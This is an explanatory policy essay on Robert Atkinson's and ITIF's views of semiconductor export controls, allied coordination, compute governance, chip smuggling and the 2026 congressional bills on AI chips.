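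In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6*, which Atkinson did not co-write, Balbontin and Ezell (2026) turned the idea into a proposal for "strategic techno-economic agreements". Countries that accepted all 15 parts of the agreement would be full members and trade without tariffs, at least in power-industry goods. Those that accepted most of the parts could become cooperating partners but might still face tariffs. Others could join a third tier as observers.

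Under the ITIF proposal, members would have to impose export controls together or not at all, and aim them at choke points. The proposal cites controls on chipmaking tools as a good model. To show the harm from acting alone, it gives the example of Teradyne, an American maker of chip test equipment, which lost revenue to a Japanese competitor because the restrictions on sales to Huawei did not apply to that firm. Requiring joint action would prevent this, but it could also let one reluctant member block a control. Atkinson's own test would still let America act alone when nobody else could supply the product.

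To join, allies would have to ban telecom equipment from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE, abolish special taxes on digital services, and pay about 0.1 percent of GDP into a fund for replacing Chinese technology. Japan's share would be about $4 billion.

In return, allies would get secure access to the American market, which is worth more now that Washington has raised tariffs. But those tariffs also give allies reason to doubt that the access would last. Balbontin and Ezell criticise the Trump administration for investigating Japan, South Korea and the European Union alongside China over excess manufacturing capacity.

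### Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of some chipmaking tools at Washington's urging, but less tightly than the United States has. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that these gaps have "meaningfully enabled" China's progress.

His main example is ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machine, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Factories can use it to make ordinary 28-nanometre chips or 7-nanometre chips that fall under American controls. The Dutch government restricts many of these machines but lets certain Chinese firms buy some models for older chips. Ball says that buyers stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines, and that every Huawei AI chip depends on these machines.

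Japan's export controls have a gap in the tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material on a chip. American rules largely stop Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling these tools to Chinese firms, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell equivalents. Ball reports that foreign competitors' sales to China jumped after the American controls began.

Atkinson could use the same facts to argue for letting American firms sell until Japan agrees to stop. Ball would first try diplomacy, then use the rule that lets Washington block foreign goods made with American technology. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends ending allies' exemptions from such rules until their controls match America's. He also wants to bar sales of tools capable of advanced production to anyone in China, since Chinese firms can get round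 blacklists. Atkinson's approach would put more tools in Chinese factories, while Ball's and McGuire's would risk the goodwill that a wider alliance needs.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would put pressure on allies. It would give them 150 days to align their controls with America's and would cover immersion machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that China provides about 20 percent of ASML's sales and that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face similar pressure. Lawmakers hope to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill before the end of 2026.

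The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. His foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

Immersion machines seem to meet Atkinson's test better than AI chips do. ASML makes nearly all of them, and China still relies on them for its most advanced production. If the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to a ban, he would have little reason under that test to oppose it.

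### The example of CoCom

The March 2026 report calls for a modern version of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used this informal body to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Atkinson and his colleagues concede that many members didn't fully comply, but think it worked far better than today's arrangements.

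*Hard Then, Harder Now* is less encouraging and reports that some controlled goods got through. In 1987, American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington imposed its own rules on allied companies, which caused political crises within the alliance.

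CoCom may still have slowed the Soviets. In 1978, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that poor enforcement had helped the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes more of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained than to the controls.

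China's economy can, as Atkinson often points out. A new CoCom would therefore probably achieve less, and allies that trade heavily with China would find it more costly to join. Even so, a delay of a few years would meet the goal of his March report, which is only to slow China down.

The growth of CoCom's control lists is a bigger problem for Atkinson's position. Officials were selective at first but came to see manufacturing know-how as the real source of military strength. A 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling even computers in commercial use, because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Atkinson wants a short list of choke points, but he also argues that civilian industries such as carmaking support military power. Officials who accepted that argument would have many reasons to lengthen the list.

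## What does his position mean for governing AI through chips?

The subsidies Atkinson supports would help the United States and its allies steer AI development through chips, but the sales to China that he defends would weaken their control. Researchers call this kind of steering compute governance, in which governments track, allocate or restrict the chips and data centres that AI developers need.

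### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the idea of governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, software and computing power to build an AI model. Anyone can copy data or software almost for free and send it abroad in seconds, but a chip can only be in one place. A leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can keep the best chips from a buyer because few companies can make them.

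Officials can also measure computing power. The Biden administration used such a measure in a January 2025 rule, described in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule would have required developers to get a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

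An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that, 30,000 H100s would take about 96 days to reach the threshold. A project that size is hard to hide. But programmers keep learning to do more with less computing, so any fixed threshold goes out of date.

Governments could use this control in three ways:

- to see who is training large models, for example by making cloud companies report their biggest customers
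- to decide who gets computing power, by capping exports or giving researchers subsidised access
- to enforce other rules, by cutting off a developer that breaks them

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, connects chips to the pace of AI development through an argument that it associates with the AI company Anthropic. According to this argument, AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, which could be dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast the leading labs develop AI. On this view, the United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too, and chip controls are a way to make that happen.

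### What Atkinson told Congress about AI

On 16 April 2026, Atkinson spoke at a House roundtable on AI and American power. According to ITIF's summary, he presented AI mainly as a way to raise productivity. If productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than forecast, he said, the economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and the annual federal deficit $640 billion smaller.

Atkinson warned that America could lose its lead because of opposition to data centres and fear of job losses. He cited polling in which 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expected more benefits than drawbacks. He said he firmly believed the Chinese respondents were right.

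Atkinson described AI as a race with China. If China won, it would gain economic leverage over the United States and its military would probably have better weapons. By his figures, America produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, but China led in research publications and in building AI into physical devices.

Eli Crane, a Republican congressman, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Atkinson told lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office. He added that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know much more about how the models work.

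He can consistently doubt that AI will kill us and still want to understand it better. But when he argues about chips, he weighs market share and national power, not the risk of losing control of AI. Chip limits meant to prevent a loss of control would have to cover American labs as well as China, while limits meant to win a race need to cover only China. His worry about the backlash against data centres suggests he would resist limits on American labs.

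### Three inferences from his chip policy

Atkinson doesn't address compute governance in his arguments for subsidies and against broad export controls, so the three points below are inferences from his position.

Subsidising chip production in allied countries would help compute governance, which works only while a few cooperative governments oversee nearly all the advanced factories. New plants in Arizona spread production over more places, but they still belong to TSMC, Intel and other firms that Washington can influence. If Chinese manufacturers took over much of the market, America and its allies could no longer withhold chips from anyone China wanted to supply. Atkinson thinks it is too late to stop China's chipmakers from catching up. If he is right, the allies can govern compute on their own only for a limited time, and after that they will need China's agreement.

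Sales to China are harder to reconcile with compute governance. Atkinson values the threat of a cut-off, but after a cut-off China would keep the chips it had already bought and could train models on them for years. Each sale therefore preserves some leverage over China but also gives up some control over its computing power.

His test for a justified control also doesn't consider how dangerous a product could be. Compute governance is concerned with what people could do with AI chips, which depends heavily on how many they have. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with American production of about 6.9 million. Huawei's output is far too small to match what American labs can do, but Atkinson's test could still treat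 its chips as a substitute.

### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, thinks they have. He told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

ITIF had expected Huawei to do better. In spring 2025, ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* cited analysts who thought Huawei's coming chips would match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. A year later, Feith reported that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged the H100, which dates from 2022.

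Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was chip bans and had never been money. Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In May 2025, an executive in Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem.

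Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told senators that without the controls China might have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He acknowledged that American sanctions on the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 convinced Chinese leaders they needed self-reliance. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replace American technology, before any significant controls applied to it. But Allen argues that wanting an industry isn't enough to build one. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. By contrast, China came to dominate solar cells without American controls to provoke it.

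He also challenges the claim that lost Chinese revenue means less American research. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for silicon wafers, wherever factories process them. A tool that ASML can't sell to China may go to Taiwan or Arizona instead, because the world still needs the chips. Nvidia seems to have replaced its Chinese customers in much the same way.

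Feith's objection to measuring success by market share is a bigger problem for Atkinson. American firms sell cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. Selling more chips to China could help Chinese companies train better models and compete with those firms abroad. Atkinson can't easily dismiss this, because he told Congress that losing the AI race would give China economic leverage and better weapons. By his own standard, he should weigh the harm to American AI companies against the benefit to Nvidia.

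### Why Chinese labs stay close anyway

The best reply to Allen and Feith is that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones despite the shortage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

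Such comparisons leave out models that American labs keep from the public. In April, for example, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Even so, a lag of a few months is small for a country with so few advanced chips of its own.

In 2025, ITIF explained this by saying that Chinese engineers get more out of weaker chips, citing DeepSeek's cheap but capable model. If that is the main reason, tighter controls would achieve little. Feith describes another method, distillation, in which a lab sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chip controls wouldn't directly stop that either.

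But Chinese labs also use a lot of American hardware. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's computing power. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned, told a Senate hearing on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers weren't sending them (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, helped Chinese customers get round the controls, but the allegations are unproven and the firm denies wrongdoing (Castro,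 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*).

Other Chinese labs rent chips in foreign data centres, and Moonshot appears to depend on such chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If the sources are right, Moonshot, the lab behind China's best open model, has kept up partly because the controls didn't stop it from renting chips abroad. Its three-month lag is then poor evidence that controls can't work, though it does show that the controls of the past few years didn't stop China from keeping up.

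### From export caps to remote access

Washington has tried to control chips outside China in two quite different ways. One was the January 2025 rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and put countries into three tiers. About 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, would have faced a cap on how many chips they could receive. The rule was the most ambitious compute governance measure so far, because it would have let one government influence where most of the world's AI capacity went.

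ITIF objected that the caps would isolate American firms and send customers to Chinese suppliers. It wanted the capped countries to build their digital infrastructure on American technology so that chipmakers would depend less on China. This resembles Atkinson's own plan to replace Chinese demand with allied demand, which would be harder if Washington limited what allies could buy. But China had few AI chips to offer them in 2025, so American firms were unlikely to lose those customers quickly.

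The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, companies then asked whether an older requirement still meant they needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China. Feith says that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia apparently bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months during the confusion. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the older requirement applied.

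That still let Chinese companies rent chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as an American-headquartered company.

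BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls by using data centres in third countries. Feith points out that these firms can also rent chips inside the United States, in Virginia.

Renting could suit Atkinson's aims better than selling. An American cloud company can see who its customer is and end the service in a day, while Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. Chinese rent would still help pay for American chips, since the cloud company has to buy them. Rhodium Group modelled a policy of this kind, in which Washington sends Chinese demand through large American cloud companies. It compared the results with strict enforcement, which would restrict renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200:

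| Policy | US computing power as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves America further ahead in every case, so gaining leverage by renting means giving up some of that lead. By 2030, the size of the lead depends greatly on how many chips China can make for itself. Under strict enforcement, fast growth in Chinese production cuts the American advantage from 17 times to 5. This supports the preference for controls on chipmaking tools that ITIF expressed in 2025, on the grounds that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Feith, who disagrees with ITIF about AI chips, also thinks tools may be the most important part of the problem.

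### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing several of these controls into law. Faisal reports that Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to put three bills into the annual defence package, and that his was the last agreement supporters needed. The bills are the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. As of 4 December, leaders expected to release the package's text within days, but Congress had not yet passed it. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

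| Bill | What it would do | Place in the defence package |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud | Not one of the three bills, though AI OVERWATCH includes language on remote access |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Included |
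| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Included |

Daniel Castro, Atkinson's successor at ITIF, has criticised these proposals and favours targeted enforcement. He accepts that Chinese companies can rent chips they can't legally buy, but fears a broad remote-access law would burden legitimate cloud services. He also thinks giving Congress a chance to block sales would make supply less predictable, even for firms that follow every rule.

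Castro's concern about predictability is reasonable, since the executive branch has reversed itself several times. But a fixed 18-month ban might be more predictable than the current case-by-case licensing, because chipmakers would at least know what they couldn't sell.

Support for the bills comes mainly from concern about China. Scott, a Republican, told the 3 December hearing that the country must not lose the race for AI leadership (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, but said people who disagree about regulation still agree on keeping American AI from China's military. None of the three bills in the package would limit how much computing power an American lab can use.

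The Chip Security Act comes closest to the monitoring that compute governance requires. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a computer in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. That could show that a chip registered in Singapore hadn't moved to Beijing, but not who was using it or for what.

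The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the choices would include "periodic" audits. Owners who know when inspectors are coming could move the evidence first. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

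Nvidia has already begun something similar, saying on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for government audits. Castro lists the Chip Security Act among the bills that go further than the remote-access proposal. Yet tracking fits Atkinson's advice better than a sales ban does, because chips that report their location would make it easier to find the middlemen he wants caught, without American firms losing any legal sales.
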